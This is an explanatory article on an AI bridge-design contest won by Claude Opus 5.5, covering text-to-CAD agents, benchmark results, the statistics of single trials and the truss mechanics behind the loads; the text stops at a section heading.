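# The Agent Wars 3D-printed bridge challenge, won by Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026

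## How a language model can design a printed bridge

In the Agent Wars bridge challenge, five AI models each designed a small bridge for a 3D printer. On 27 September 2026, the video creator Roberto Nickson reported that the design from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had carried the most weight. Models of this kind produce only text, so turning their output into a bridge that can hold weight requires ordinary design software, a printer and a person to assemble the parts.

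### What a bridge has to do

A bridge carries a load across a span. The load is the bridge's own weight plus whatever people put on it, and the span is the distance between its supports. The load pushes down, the supports push up at the ends, and the material in between passes the force between them. A bar is in tension when the forces at its ends stretch it, as a hanging bucket stretches its rope, and in compression when they squeeze it, as a tabletop squeezes the table's legs.

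Three bars pinned together at their ends form a triangle. If it stands on two supports and a weight hangs from its top corner, the two sloping bars carry the weight down to the supports and are in compression. The bottom bar is in tension because it keeps their lower ends from sliding apart. The triangle can't change shape unless a bar changes length, whereas a square of four pinned bars folds flat when pushed.

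A truss is a frame of such triangles. Its bars carry the load mostly by pushing and pulling along their length, which uses the plastic more efficiently than a plank does by bending. A thin bar in compression can still bow sideways and fail early. The designer decides where the joints go, which bars run between them and how thick each bar is. These choices can be written as coordinates and thicknesses, so a text file can hold the whole design.

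### Models, agents and harnesses

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers requests in text, including code. Many current models also accept images. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists text and images as input, and only text as output, for Claude Opus 5, an earlier version of the winning model. Such a model can take in a picture of a bridge but can answer only in writing.

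The model acts as an agent when it works through a task in many steps, using tools and checking the results before it chooses the next step. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), which covers a library of instructions for engineering agents, describes this as interleaving reasoning with actions and observations. In bridge design, the action might be running a script, and the observation might be an error message or a picture of the resulting shape.

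The tools come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it files, instructions and a place to run code. The choice of harness can change the result. Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same thirty written descriptions of mechanical parts in two harnesses. It earned 50.87% of the available credit in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 42.79% in mini-swe-agent. Claude Code was clearly ahead on nine parts and behind on one. Over the full set of a hundred tasks, though, the gap was only about three points, which could be chance. Some tests leave harnesses out for this reason. Official scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 count only the model's own performance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. A design contest can't easily do that, so it compares each model together with its harness.

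Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In its notes on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives "high" as the default and offers two higher settings, "extra" and "max", at which the model uses more tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes) to get better results. The results are usually better, but The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 scored lower at "max" on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a set scoring rule.

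### From a request to a solid shape

The first AI tools for 3D modelling produced a bare shape, often from a picture. *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026) explains that these shapes were no use for mechanical parts because their dimensions were inevitably wrong. In the later approach, the model writes the steps that a computer-aided design (CAD) program follows to build the object. Several scripting languages exist for this, and *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026) attributes the popularity of one, CadQuery, to its use of Python, a programming language that models already write well.

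Here is a CadQuery script for a single bar with a hole for a pin at one end:

```python
import cadquery as cq

length, width, thickness = 120, 12, 6    # millimetres
pin = 5.0
clearance = 0.3

bar = (
    cq.Workplane("XY")
    .box(length, width, thickness)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .center(52, 0)
    .hole(pin + clearance)
)

print(bar.solids().size())              # separate pieces: should be 1
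print(bar.faces("%CYLINDER").size())    # round holes: should be 1
print(bar.val().Volume())               # cubic millimetres of plastic
cq.exporters.export(bar, "bar.stl")
```

The middle block makes a box, picks its top face, moves 52 mm from the centre towards one end and drills a hole through the box. Running it produces an exact solid, which the computer stores as faces, edges and corners. The last line saves the shape in a file that printing software can read.

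The three `print` lines are checks. If the model had typed 520 instead of 52, for example, the script would still run without an error, but it would drill the hole far beyond the end of the bar and save a bar with no hole. The second check would then return 0 instead of 1, and an agent that reads the output could go back and fix the number.

*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (Mallis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this sort that is hard to catch by eye. A script was supposed to join two shapes into one, but a test on the result detected two separate solids. The model then changed the design so that the shapes overlapped. In a truss, the same mistake would leave a bar that looks attached in every picture but comes off the printer loose. Pictures were generally a weak check in these experiments. Showing GPT-5.2 four views of its own work raised its rate of fully correct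 parts from 48.0% to 48.5% on detailed requests and did not improve it on vaguer ones.

Checking whether the bar is strong enough requires a separate calculation that uses the load and the properties of the plastic, neither of which is in the CAD script.

### From the solid to plastic

A program called a slicer then cuts the solid into thin horizontal layers and writes the printer's movements for each one. At a common layer height of 0.2 mm, the bar above becomes thirty layers when laid flat. The printer melts a plastic thread, called filament, and lays it down along those paths, layer by layer. The slicer also estimates the printing time and the amount of filament needed. The bar has a volume of about 8,500 cubic millimetres, so it would weigh roughly 10.5 grams if printed solid in PLA, a common printing plastic. Slicers usually leave the inside of a part partially hollow, so the actual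 weight would be lower. An agent whose harness includes a slicer can read the slicer's estimates and trim a design that is too heavy.

A language model can also plan for the way printed plastic behaves. The bond between layers is weaker than the plastic within a layer, so a bar printed standing on end is easier to pull apart than the same bar printed flat. *AgentsCAD* (2026) describes a system designed to account for such behavior. One agent proposes changes to a part's orientation and geometry, and another checks them. They repeat this until the design is good enough, and then the researchers print it.

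Once printing starts, the model usually receives no further information, even if a corner lifts off the bed or a layer fails to stick. Some research systems watch the print through a camera, and *AgentsCAD* mentions one by Jadhav and colleagues. Without a camera, a person has to send the model a photograph or a measurement.

### Why the bridge comes in pieces

A two-foot bridge is about 610 mm long, much longer than the build volume of common desktop printers. Bambu Lab lists the P1S's build volume as 256 mm in each direction, and Prusa's MK4S has a bed of 250 by 210 mm. Even the diagonal from a bottom corner of the P1S's build volume to the opposite top corner is only about 443 mm. A straight 610 mm bar would have to be printed in three pieces if they lay parallel to the edge of the bed, or in two if they lay diagonally.

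Those pieces then have to fit together. A pin drawn 5 mm wide won't go into a hole drawn 5 mm wide, because the soft plastic spreads a little during printing and holes tend to come out slightly small. Designers leave a gap called the clearance, commonly a few tenths of a millimetre, which is why the script adds 0.3 mm to the width of the hole. The right amount depends on the printer, the filament and how tight the joint should be, so a language model has to guess from general advice unless someone has measured a test piece for it. If the clearance is too large, each pin can shift before it meets the wall of its hole, and a bridge with many loose joints sags before its bars properly take up the load.

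A design with more parts also has more places where they might not fit together. *ASSEMCAD* (2026) explains that, in text-to-CAD generally, the parts of an assembly have to be correct individually and also meet in the right places and connect properly. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rebuild three multi-part objects from engineering drawings. A sliding mechanism fit together as intended. Every part of a vise was a valid solid, but some overlapped because their dimensions were wrong. A six-cylinder engine could not be assembled because some parts lacked holes for pipes and neighbouring parts.

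Software can catch some assembly problems before printing. *Agent-Aided Design for Dynamic CAD Models* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes files that define an object's parts and joints, and a solver checks whether the parts could physically go together. After printing, a person still has to clear scraps of plastic out of the holes, push in the pins and find out which joints are too tight.

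### How well current models turn text into CAD

Mallis and colleagues tested this on 200 objects, each with a vague request and a detailed one that gives exact dimensions. For each request, they had a model write an average of about fifteen small programs that check the finished solid, much as the `print` lines above do. A design must pass every check. To make the checks strict, the researchers produced deliberately faulty versions of each object and revised the checks until they caught the faults. The revised checks for detailed requests caught 79% of a fresh batch of faulty objects.

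The best model in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is older than the one that won the bridge contest. Given ten examples but no chance to run its code, it got 51.0% of the detailed requests fully right, and 15.5% of its scripts failed to run. When it could run the code and repair errors, every script ran and the pass rate rose to 58.0%. When it used its own checks and had the code output measurements, it passed 62.5% of the detailed requests and 81.0% of the vague ones. The models had more trouble getting sizes, volumes and the positions of features right than making a valid solid.

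One of the thirty written descriptions that Chen and colleagues used is of a part shaped much like a flat bridge truss. The part is a plate 549 mm long and 8 mm thick, with diagonal webs between seventeen triangular openings, and the description specifies 86 dimensions. Nine of thirteen pairings of model and harness scored zero, including both with Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall score on the benchmark. In Claude Code, its plate had twelve dimensions that were wrong or that the scoring program could not find, and ten such failures are enough for a zero. Its other attempt ended in an error. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, got a nearly perfect score of 0.999.

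That zero is limited evidence of how well a model can design a bridge, because the task was to reproduce somebody else's plate. A model that designs its own bridge picks the dimensions, and a bar 2 mm longer than planned does no harm if the neighbouring bars allow for it. The plate does show that a strong model can make a dozen slips in one attempt at a drawing with dozens of related numbers.

Scores in this area go out of date within months. In *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future*, Stevenson (2026) reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 0.835 with tools on BenchCAD 2.1, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same configuration. The benchmark's tasks include rebuilding whole assemblies from drawings.

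A design can meet every requirement on a checklist and still not work. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra twelve written requests at its highest reasoning effort. It met every listed requirement in all twelve, and eleven of the results were valid solids. Each request took about four rounds of revision on average, and between 23 minutes and more than three hours. One request, for a gear-driven robot gripper with two fingers, listed twelve requirements. The design met them all, but nothing fastened the small driving gear to the motor's shaft, so the motor could not have moved the fingers.

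## The bridge challenge: rules, results and what one attempt can show

The bridge contest was the second episode of Agent Wars, a series in which Roberto Nickson gives several AI models the same task. The news site RuntimeWire reported the results from Nickson's post of 27 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the winner, Claude Opus 5.5, is dated 22 September, five days before the post. Two other entrants were also released that month, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, according to Real Python, a site for programmers. The remaining entrants were Grok 4.7, from SpaceX's AI division, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All five ran at "High" reasoning effort, but each company defines that label itself, so the models did not necessarily do equal amounts of work.

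### Rules and results

Each bridge had to span two feet, use at most 500 g of filament and print in under 18 hours. The rules also specified the load's weight and position.

The 500 g filament limit is only enough for a solid PLA plank about 66 mm wide and 10 mm thick across the span, with nothing left over to rest on the supports. To make the bridge deeper or wider, a designer has to leave holes in it and decide where the plastic adds the most strength. Knowing the position of the load helps, because the bars near the load and those leading from it to the supports carry most of the force. The time limit gives some reason to keep the shape simple, since a shape with many small details can take longer to print than a plain one of the same weight.

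Three of the five designs became bridges that carried a load.

| Model | Company | Outcome | Load | Load compared with weight of filament used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Carried a load | About 130 lb (59 kg), estimated | About 134 times |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Carried a load | At most about 28 lb (13 kg) | About 25 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Carried a load | At most about 20 lb (9 kg), estimated | About 18 times |
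| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Could not stand | None | None |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Could not be assembled | None | None |

The upper limits for Muse Spark and GPT-6 Astra are calculated from the last column and the 500 g rule. A bridge that holds 25 times the weight of its filament, and contains no more than 500 g of it, can hold at most about 12.5 kg, allowing for rounding. Claude's bridge held 59 kg, or 134 times the weight of its filament, so it contained about 440 g, which is 60 g under the limit.

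### The two failures

Grok's bridge failed before anyone could load it. A structure weighing half a kilogram or less puts very little force on its own bars, so weak plastic is unlikely to make an empty bridge fall over. The bridge's shape is a more likely cause. Feet at different heights make a bridge rock, a tall frame on a narrow base tips, and a frame without enough diagonal bars folds at its joints.

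Kimi's design did not result in a complete bridge. Some faults that keep parts from fitting together are much easier to fix than others. A few minutes of filing can fix a pin that is 0.2 mm too thick, but a bar with no joint at one end has to be redrawn. Whether a design counts as a bridge can therefore depend on how much filing and forcing the person assembling it allows.

Neither failure shows how strong the design was. Kimi's bars might have made a strong truss if the joints had fitted, but a contest that scores only the load gives that design the same result as a hopeless one.

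### How far to trust the loads

Dividing the load by the filament's weight is a fair way to compare bridges of slightly different sizes, but "filament used" can include plastic that is no longer in the bridge. A printer can't print on empty air, so the slicer adds light scaffolds, called supports, under overhangs, and a person later snaps them off and throws them away. If a tenth of Claude's 440 g had gone into supports, the finished bridge would have weighed 396 g and held about 149 times its own weight. A design that needs many supports therefore scores lower than it would if only the finished bridge were weighed. This effect is far too small to explain the results, though. For Muse Spark's bridge to match Claude's, more than 80% of its filament would have had to go into supports.

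The loads for Claude and GPT-6 Astra are estimates, while the load for Meta's Muse Spark is not. An estimate might come from adding up the labels on gym weights or from someone guessing their own body weight, and either method could easily be off by 10 or 20%. Errors of that size would not change the winner. Muse Spark's bridge held at most about 28 lb, so Claude's load would have to be less than a quarter of the estimate for the order to change. Second place is much less secure. If GPT-6 Astra's bridge held 40% more than estimated, it would match Muse Spark's in load per gram.

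A load figure gives a bridge's strength only if the bridge broke at that load. If it held 130 lb until someone took the weights off, its strength is higher by an unknown amount. A fair comparison between two bridges also requires loading them at the same speed and in the same spot, since a weight dropped onto a bridge produces a larger force than one lowered gently.

### What the published account leaves out

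RuntimeWire's report does not give the prompt, the harness, the number of attempts, the filament type or how Nickson estimated the loads. Each of these could affect the ranking.

Part of the gap between the bridges could reflect how the models read the prompt, if its wording left the goal unclear. A model trying to build a bridge that holds a given load may reasonably stop strengthening it once its calculations show a safety margin, and might use the remaining plastic to make assembly easier. A model trying to build the strongest bridge possible will keep adding plastic until it reaches 500 g.

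The harness determines whether the model can run a script to calculate the force in each bar. If Nickson used a different harness for each model, part of the gap between the bridges' results may come from the harnesses. A difference in harness may also account for part of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5's two scores in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

Extra attempts raise a model's chance of winning. Suppose two models are equally good, and a tester keeps the best of three bridges from one and the only bridge from the other. Each of the four bridges is equally likely to be the best, so the model with three tries has a three in four chance of winning. Nothing suggests that Nickson did this, and five days limited how many bridges anyone could have printed from the winning model. In those 120 hours, a single printer could finish six 18-hour prints, one after another. Early access to the model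 or a second printer would raise that number.

Filament matters less to the comparison if every bridge was printed in the same kind of plastic, because a weak or brittle plastic would have handicapped them all. It would still affect the absolute figures, since 130 lb is harder to reach with a weaker plastic.

Nickson did publish details of this sort for the first episode. *Which AI Makes the Best Marketing Websites?*, a post in Nickson's newsletter, The Signal, named the harness for each model and linked to the prompts, the scoring, and the time and cost of each website. No similar write-up of the bridge episode seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

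### Nickson's paid work for the companies

Nickson disclosed paid work for every company in the contest except Kimi's maker, and promised "completely honest tests".

Payments of this kind are now common in the business. Entrepreneur's *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that generative AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertising in the United States in 2025. The payments in the headline are for partnerships that last several months, and neither Google nor Microsoft had a model in the bridge contest. More ordinary deals are smaller. Aftermath cites the business influencer Megan Lieu, whose largest contracts are normally around $30,000 and whose biggest AI sponsor has been Anthropic. These figures indicate the scale of the market but don't show what Nickson earned.

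The disclosure counts in Nickson's favour, since readers can allow for an interest they know about. The payments also give no simple reason to expect a win for Claude. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all paid, so a tester who wanted to please clients would have had to disappoint two of them. SpaceX also paid, and its bridge fell over. The payments raise the most concern about the result for Moonshot, the only company that had not paid, whose model finished without a bridge. If the parts were nearly right, a little more patience in assembling them could have changed that result.

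The promise also has some value, because a creator's income depends on an audience that can leave. But it can't settle the small decisions a builder makes without any wish to cheat, such as whether to reprint a part with a rough surface, how hard to push a tight pin, or when to stop adding weight. Someone who expects a certain model to do well may make those decisions differently for it. Engineers deal with this by writing rules for these cases in advance, or by having the bridges loaded by someone who doesn't know which model designed which. Both are easy to do in a contest of five bridges.

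### What one bridge from each model can establish

If every figure is right and Nickson treated all five designs alike, Claude's bridge was stronger than the other four. This one result does not show that Claude Opus 5.5 is better at designing bridges, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. Its next design might have another layout, or an error in one dimension that ruins a joint.

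One measure of a model's reliability is its success rate, the share of its bridges that would stand and carry a load if it designed a great many under the same rules. Statisticians commonly rule out a success rate only if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. A model with a 95% success rate has a 5% chance of failing a single try, so Grok's fallen bridge is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate from zero to 95%. By the same reasoning, the winner's single success is compatible with any rate from 5% upwards.

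More tries narrow the range quickly. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model, when asked to cut the loading times of every page in a web app, succeeded in 39 of 40 tries. By the same standard, that result rules out success rates below about 89%. It covers only one software task, chosen by the model's maker, but it is informative about that task.

A model often gets different results on repeated attempts at the same problem. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, describes a text game in which an agent has to explore a dungeon and form hypotheses about how it works. Claude Fable 5 worked out a puzzle about a rotating room in two trials out of three, so a single trial would not have shown that its results varied. Claude Opus 5 later became the first model to complete the whole dungeon, but derekjames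 had changed the harness the night before, so the new harness may be partly responsible.

A single try is still worth something. Take Claude's success and Grok's failure, and assume at the start that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each model. Before the contest, the chance that Claude has the higher rate is one half. After one success and one failure, it is

∫₀¹ 2x · (2x − x²) dx = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6.

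Here 2x is the updated probability density for Claude's rate, and 2x − x² is the updated probability that Grok's rate lies below x. Odds of five to one are a reasonable basis for a guess, but the guess still has a one in six chance of being wrong.

### How many bridges a ranking needs

Ranking the bridges that stood raises a similar problem. Suppose two models are equally good, meaning that their bridges' loads vary in the same way from design to design. If each makes one bridge, each model has a 1/2 chance of winning. If each makes three, the first model's bridges can occupy the six places in the ranking in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 equally likely ways, and only one puts them in the top three. So the chance that every bridge of the first model beats every bridge of the second is 1/20. With four bridges each, it is 1/70.

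Some model always comes first in a contest with five entrants, and nobody picks the winner in advance, so the fair comparison is the chance that any one of five equally good models takes all the top places.

| Bridges per model | A named model beats an equal rival with every bridge | Any one of five equal models takes all the top places | Highest success rate compatible with failing every time | Most printing time for all five models |
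|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Certain | 95% | 90 hours |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/9 | 78% | 180 hours |
| 3 | 1/20 | 1/91 | 63% | 270 hours |
| 4 | 1/70 | 1/969 | 53% | 360 hours |

The first row describes the actual contest, assuming one bridge from each model. A hobbyist could manage the third row, which requires fifteen bridges, at most 7.5 kg of filament and a little over eleven days of printing on one machine. A clean sweep with that many bridges would be hard to attribute to luck.

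Contests that run entirely in software can have many more rounds, because each one takes only computing time. *Agent Island* ranks 49 models using 999 games in which they compete against one another, persuasion matters and one player wins. It uses a Plackett–Luce model, a statistical method that estimates each player's skill from the order in which players finish. The paper's Bayesian version of the method also gives the uncertainty in each estimate, so a reader can see whether two neighbours in the ranking really differ. GPT-5.5 scored 5.64, well ahead of GPT-5.2 in second place at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex in third at 2.86. A ranking based on one game would have contained the same kind of information as the bridge table.

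### What the large margin adds

Claude won by a large margin, which the placings alone don't show. Its bridge held about 5.4 times as much per gram of filament as Muse Spark's. A win that large is harder to attribute to a lucky design than a narrow one would be.

What one attempt can show depends on how widely a single model's bridges vary. Suppose that two models are equally good, that about two-thirds of each model's bridges hold between half and twice its typical load, and that the logarithm of the load follows a bell curve. One of the two bridges will then beat the other by a factor of 5.4 or more in about 9% of contests. If two-thirds of the bridges fall within a factor of 1.5 of the typical load, the figure drops to about 0.3%. If they fall within a factor of three, it rises to 28%. These figures assume that the two models were chosen before the contest, so they change if the winner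 and runner-up are picked for comparison after seeing all the results.

Nobody has published the loads of several bridges by the same model under Nickson's rules, so the spread is unknown. There is reason to think it is wide, because small mistakes can have large effects, as Claude Opus 5.5's zero for the long plate with triangular openings showed. A bridge in which one important bar misses its joint may hold a tenth of the planned load. Claude's margin is therefore good evidence that it produced a much better design on this occasion, and moderate evidence that it would usually do so. The second and third place results differ by a factor of only about 1.4 in load per gram, and one of those figures is an estimate, so they are almost no evidence of which model would usually do better.

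Other results make Claude's win less surprising. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of complex command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra 57.9%, according to *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Designing a bridge by writing and running scripts draws on some of the same skills. But Exame also reports Anthropic's caution that, among models this capable, differences in such scores have become a less reliable guide to differences in real use.

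### Loading a bridge again or asking for a new one

The test in a contest like this can be repeated in several ways. Reloading the same bridge checks the load measurement, provided the first loading did no damage. Printing the same files again and loading the new copy also shows how much the printer, the plastic and the assembly affect the result. Only asking the model for a new design in a fresh session shows how much its designs vary.

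The difference matters because it is tempting to print one good design ten times and count ten results. Suppose, for illustration, that designs by the same model typically differ by a factor of 2 in strength, while copies of one design differ by only 15%. Variations of this kind add up as squared logarithms, so the uncertainty in the model's typical load is

√(D²/m + C²/(m × k)),

where D = ln 2 is the variation between designs, C = ln 1.15 is the variation between copies, m is the number of designs and k is the number of copies of each.

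Testing one copy of one design lets us estimate the model's typical load to within a factor of about 2.03. Testing ten copies of that design reduces the factor only to 2.00, while testing ten different designs once each reduces it to 1.25.

Reprinting a design can instead help show why it failed. If Kimi's parts fit together when made on a second printer with slightly looser holes, the fault would lie mostly in the clearance, and otherwise in the drawing. Someone who wants to use Claude's bridge rather than judge Claude should also care more about copies than about new designs.

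Even ten designs from each model would show only how well the models design this particular bridge. A model that does well with a two-foot span and a load in a known place might do badly with a longer span or a load that moves. Testing that requires different briefs, with several designs for each.

### What a physical test adds

Testing a bridge under a real load exposes faults that a rendered image or a checklist can hide. Grok's and Kimi's bridges both failed, but judges who scored only pictures of the five bridges might well have given them respectable marks. Similarly, anyone who had built GPT-6 Astra's robot gripper would have noticed at once that the motor did not move the fingers.

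Scoring by load also removes the judge's taste from the result, and the score has no maximum. On many benchmarks, the best models all score near full marks (saturation) or have seen the answers in their training data (contamination). *Agent Island* avoids fixed tasks for these reasons. A bridge contest has some of the same protection. Models have certainly read about truss bridges, but no answer key lists the best 500 g design for a given printer, and a later model's bridge can always hold more.

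In a physical test, the builder's work affects the result. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) saw this on a larger scale when they had four weeks to design, make and test a small jet engine with AI as their main engineering partner. In MIT's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, Zolti Spakovszky, who directs the university's gas turbine laboratory, concludes that manufacturing remained the slowest step and that design and analysis did not hold the teams back. A printed bridge is far simpler, but someone still has to print and handle it before it can be measured. That is another reason to use the same printer, settings and plastic for every entry.

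Any new contest would have different entrants. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, according to Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #194*, 2026), and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 later that month (*AI #196*). No rerun with these models seems to have appeared by early December. The most informative rerun would include Claude Opus 5.5 and ask it for new designs, which would allow a comparison with the newer models and provide the first real check on the September result.

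## Why bridges of nearly equal weight can differ sevenfold in strength

GPT-6 Astra's bridge used 1 g more filament than Claude Opus 5.5's, according to RuntimeWire's report of Nickson's results. It held 18 times its own filament weight, which works out to about 17.5 lb, while Claude's held an estimated 130 lb. Bridges with the same amount of plastic can differ this much because strength depends on where the plastic is placed.

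The simplest example is a solid plank made from 500 g of PLA, 66 mm wide and 10 mm thick. With a weight at the middle of a two-foot span, it reaches a stress of 50 newtons per square millimetre, roughly what printed PLA can stand, at about 81 lb if it lies flat and about 535 lb if it stands on its long edge. The bending strength of a rectangular beam is proportional to its width and to the square of its height, so turning the plank on edge makes it 6.6 times as strong at the same weight.

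Neither plank would make a good bridge. The flat one would sag by about 100 mm and slide off its supports before it broke. The upright one would fall over, and even with its ends held upright, it would twist sideways at around 200 lb. A truss keeps the upright plank's height, leaves out most of the plastic in the middle, and uses some of the plastic saved to make the bridge wider.

### The force in the long bars

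RuntimeWire's report doesn't give the load's position, so the example below assumes that the weight hangs from the middle of the bridge and that the bridge rests on a support at each end.

A 130 lb weight pulls down with a force of 578 newtons (N), and each support pushes up with half of that, 289 N. The middle of the bridge is 0.305 m from either support, so each support's push has a turning effect there of 289 × 0.305 = 88 newton-metres (N·m). Engineers call this turning effect the bending moment. It is greatest under the load, and for a central load P on a span L it is

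M = PL/4.

In a truss, the long top and bottom members, called chords, resist the bending moment. The top chord is in compression and the bottom chord is in tension, with equal force. The force in each chord is the bending moment divided by the depth of the truss, which is the distance between the chords. In a truss 100 mm deep, each chord carries about 880 N, more than the weight on the bridge. At a depth of 50 mm, the force doubles to about 1,760 N.

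The same balance of moments applies at much smaller sizes. *Volumetric Additive Manufacturing of Silica Glass with Microscale Computed Axial Lithography* (2021) uses it to estimate the stress in printed glass trusses loaded at the middle. In one test, the bottom member broke first, and the truss kept carrying load until the top members also failed.

### How thick the bars have to be

RuntimeWire's report doesn't name the plastic, so the example uses PLA with a strength of 50 megapascals (MPa, the same as newtons per square millimetre) and a stiffness of 3 gigapascals (GPa). Stiffness is the stress divided by the fraction by which the plastic stretches. Leśniowski, Stawiarski and Barski (2025), in *Enhancing the Performance of FFF-Printed Parts*, give 53 to 72 MPa and 2.5 to 3.8 GPa for PLA pulled along its printed lines. *Effects of testing speed on the tensile and mode I fracture behavior*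 reports lower values, 39 to 48 MPa and 1.3 to 1.9 GPa, so the example may overstate the plastic's strength and especially its stiffness.

The bottom chord is easy to size. To carry 880 N at 50 MPa, it needs a cross-section of about 18 mm², which a square bar 4.2 mm on a side provides.

A top chord that thin would bow sideways and collapse long before the plastic crushed. This is buckling, and the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler published a formula for it in 1744. A straight bar of length ℓ, free to rotate at both ends, buckles at a force of

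F = π²EI/ℓ²,

where E is the stiffness of the material and I measures how far the cross-section spreads from its centre line. For a square bar with side a, I = a⁴/12. If the joints hold the top chord in place every 100 mm, each stretch needs a side of about 7.7 mm, or 60 mm², to carry 880 N. That is more than three times the cross-section of the bottom chord for the same force. The stress at the moment of buckling is about 15 MPa, less than a third of what the plastic can take.

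The depth of the truss and the distance between joints change these figures as follows.

| Depth of truss | Force in each chord | Bottom chord | Top chord, joints every 50 mm | Top chord, joints every 100 mm | Top chord, joints every 200 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm | 1,760 N | 35 mm² | 42 mm² | 85 mm² | 169 mm² |
| 100 mm | 880 N | 18 mm² | 30 mm² | 60 mm² | 120 mm² |
| 150 mm | 590 N | 12 mm² | 24 mm² | 49 mm² | 98 mm² |

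Doubling the distance between joints doubles the plastic that the top chord needs. Doubling the depth halves the plastic in the bottom chord but cuts the plastic in the top chord by only 29%. A deeper bridge also needs more plastic between the chords, because the bars there are longer and some of them are in compression too.

If those bars are sized the same way, a complete truss 100 mm deep weighs about 80 g. Two such trusses side by side, each carrying half the load, weigh just over 100 g together. Claude's bridge used about 440 g, so by this ideal calculation it had roughly four times the plastic it needed for 130 lb. It is harder to explain why another bridge, at 441 g, held only 17.5 lb.

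A single thin bar could explain a sevenfold difference in strength. The force at which a square bar buckles depends on the fourth power of its side, so making the top chord 4.7 mm thick instead of 7.7 mm would lower the bridge's limit from 130 lb to about 17.5 lb. The thinner chord would save less than 30 g of plastic, which a designer could easily have put somewhere less useful. A 7.7 mm chord with joints 272 mm apart would be just as weak. Nobody has published the dimensions of GPT-6 Astra's bridge, so there is no way to tell whether anything like this happened.

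### Thin bars, hollow bars and printing time

Splitting a compression bar into several thinner ones also weakens it. Seven thin bars side by side, with the same total cross-section as one thick bar and nothing tying them together, buckle at a seventh of the load that buckles the thick bar.

GPT-6 Astra's bridge took over six hours longer to print than Claude's, though the two used nearly the same amount of filament. If Astra's print stayed within the 18-hour limit, Claude's took less than 12 hours. Many thin bars would lengthen a print, because the printer spends more time starting, stopping and moving between them. Thinner layers or a slower speed setting would also lengthen it, and neither necessarily makes a bridge weaker, so the printing time is at most weak evidence about the bridge's shape.

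Hollow bars resist bowing better than solid bars of the same weight, because plastic near the centre line does little to resist bowing and a hollow bar puts it further out. Challapalli and Li (2020), in *3D printable biomimetic rod with superior buckling resistance designed by machine learning*, simulated 1,500 rods, each 100 mm long, with cross-sections that imitate plant stems, quills and shells. They printed some of them in PLA, and the measured buckling loads agreed with the simulations. The better shapes held more than twice as much as plain solid or hollow rods of the same mass. Even in the lightest rods, the stress stayed far below the strength of the plastic.

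A hollow bar with thin, flat walls can fail early because the walls can ripple while the bar as a whole stays straight. *Investigation of Buckling and Failure in Thin-Walled Columns* (Baranovskyi, Wysmulski and colleagues, 2025) reports a compression test on a square PLA tube 200 mm tall and 40 mm wide, with walls 1.24 mm thick and a mass of 45 g. By Euler's formula, with a stiffness of 3 GPa, the tube as a whole shouldn't bow until about 36,000 N, but it began to buckle at 1,175 N and failed at about 2,700 N. A model that applied Euler's formula correctly, but only to the whole bar, would have overestimated this tube's strength about thirteenfold.

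### Print direction and layer bonds

The example treats PLA as equally strong in every direction, but printed PLA is not. *Optimisation of Strength Properties of FDM Printed Parts* describes tests by Abdelrhman and colleagues in which tensile strength was 29.4 MPa in the best build direction and 14.7 MPa in the worst. In *The Influence of Manufacturing Parameters on the Mechanical Behaviour*, a specimen pulled across its layers broke between them. With a strength of 14.7 MPa, the 18 mm² bottom chord would break when the bridge carried 38 lb.

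Stiffness depends on direction even more. Leśniowski and colleagues also list values for PLA printed in a criss-cross pattern, with lines at 45 degrees to the pull. Its strength is only slightly lower, at 48 to 60 MPa, but its stiffness drops to between 1.1 and 1.3 GPa. A compression bar with that stiffness buckles at about 40% of the load in the example, which lowers the bridge's strength from 130 lb to around 50 lb. The figures come from different studies, and the loss would normally be smaller because a real bar usually has a few lines running lengthwise around its outside. Still, a slicer setting that barely affects an ordinary strength test could noticeably weaken a truss.

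Some designs avoid the problem by having almost nothing in compression. *A Framework for Teaching the Fundamentals of Additive Manufacturing* (2015) describes a student bridge that spanned a 12-inch gap with a single ribbon of ABS, another printing plastic. The students printed it folded up and then unrolled it, so full lengths of printed line carried the load in tension. Flexible hooks held it to the beams of the test rig. A ribbon like this works only if the rig can resist its inward pull. Its ends would slide together if it merely rested on its supports.

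### Joints and the place where the weight hangs

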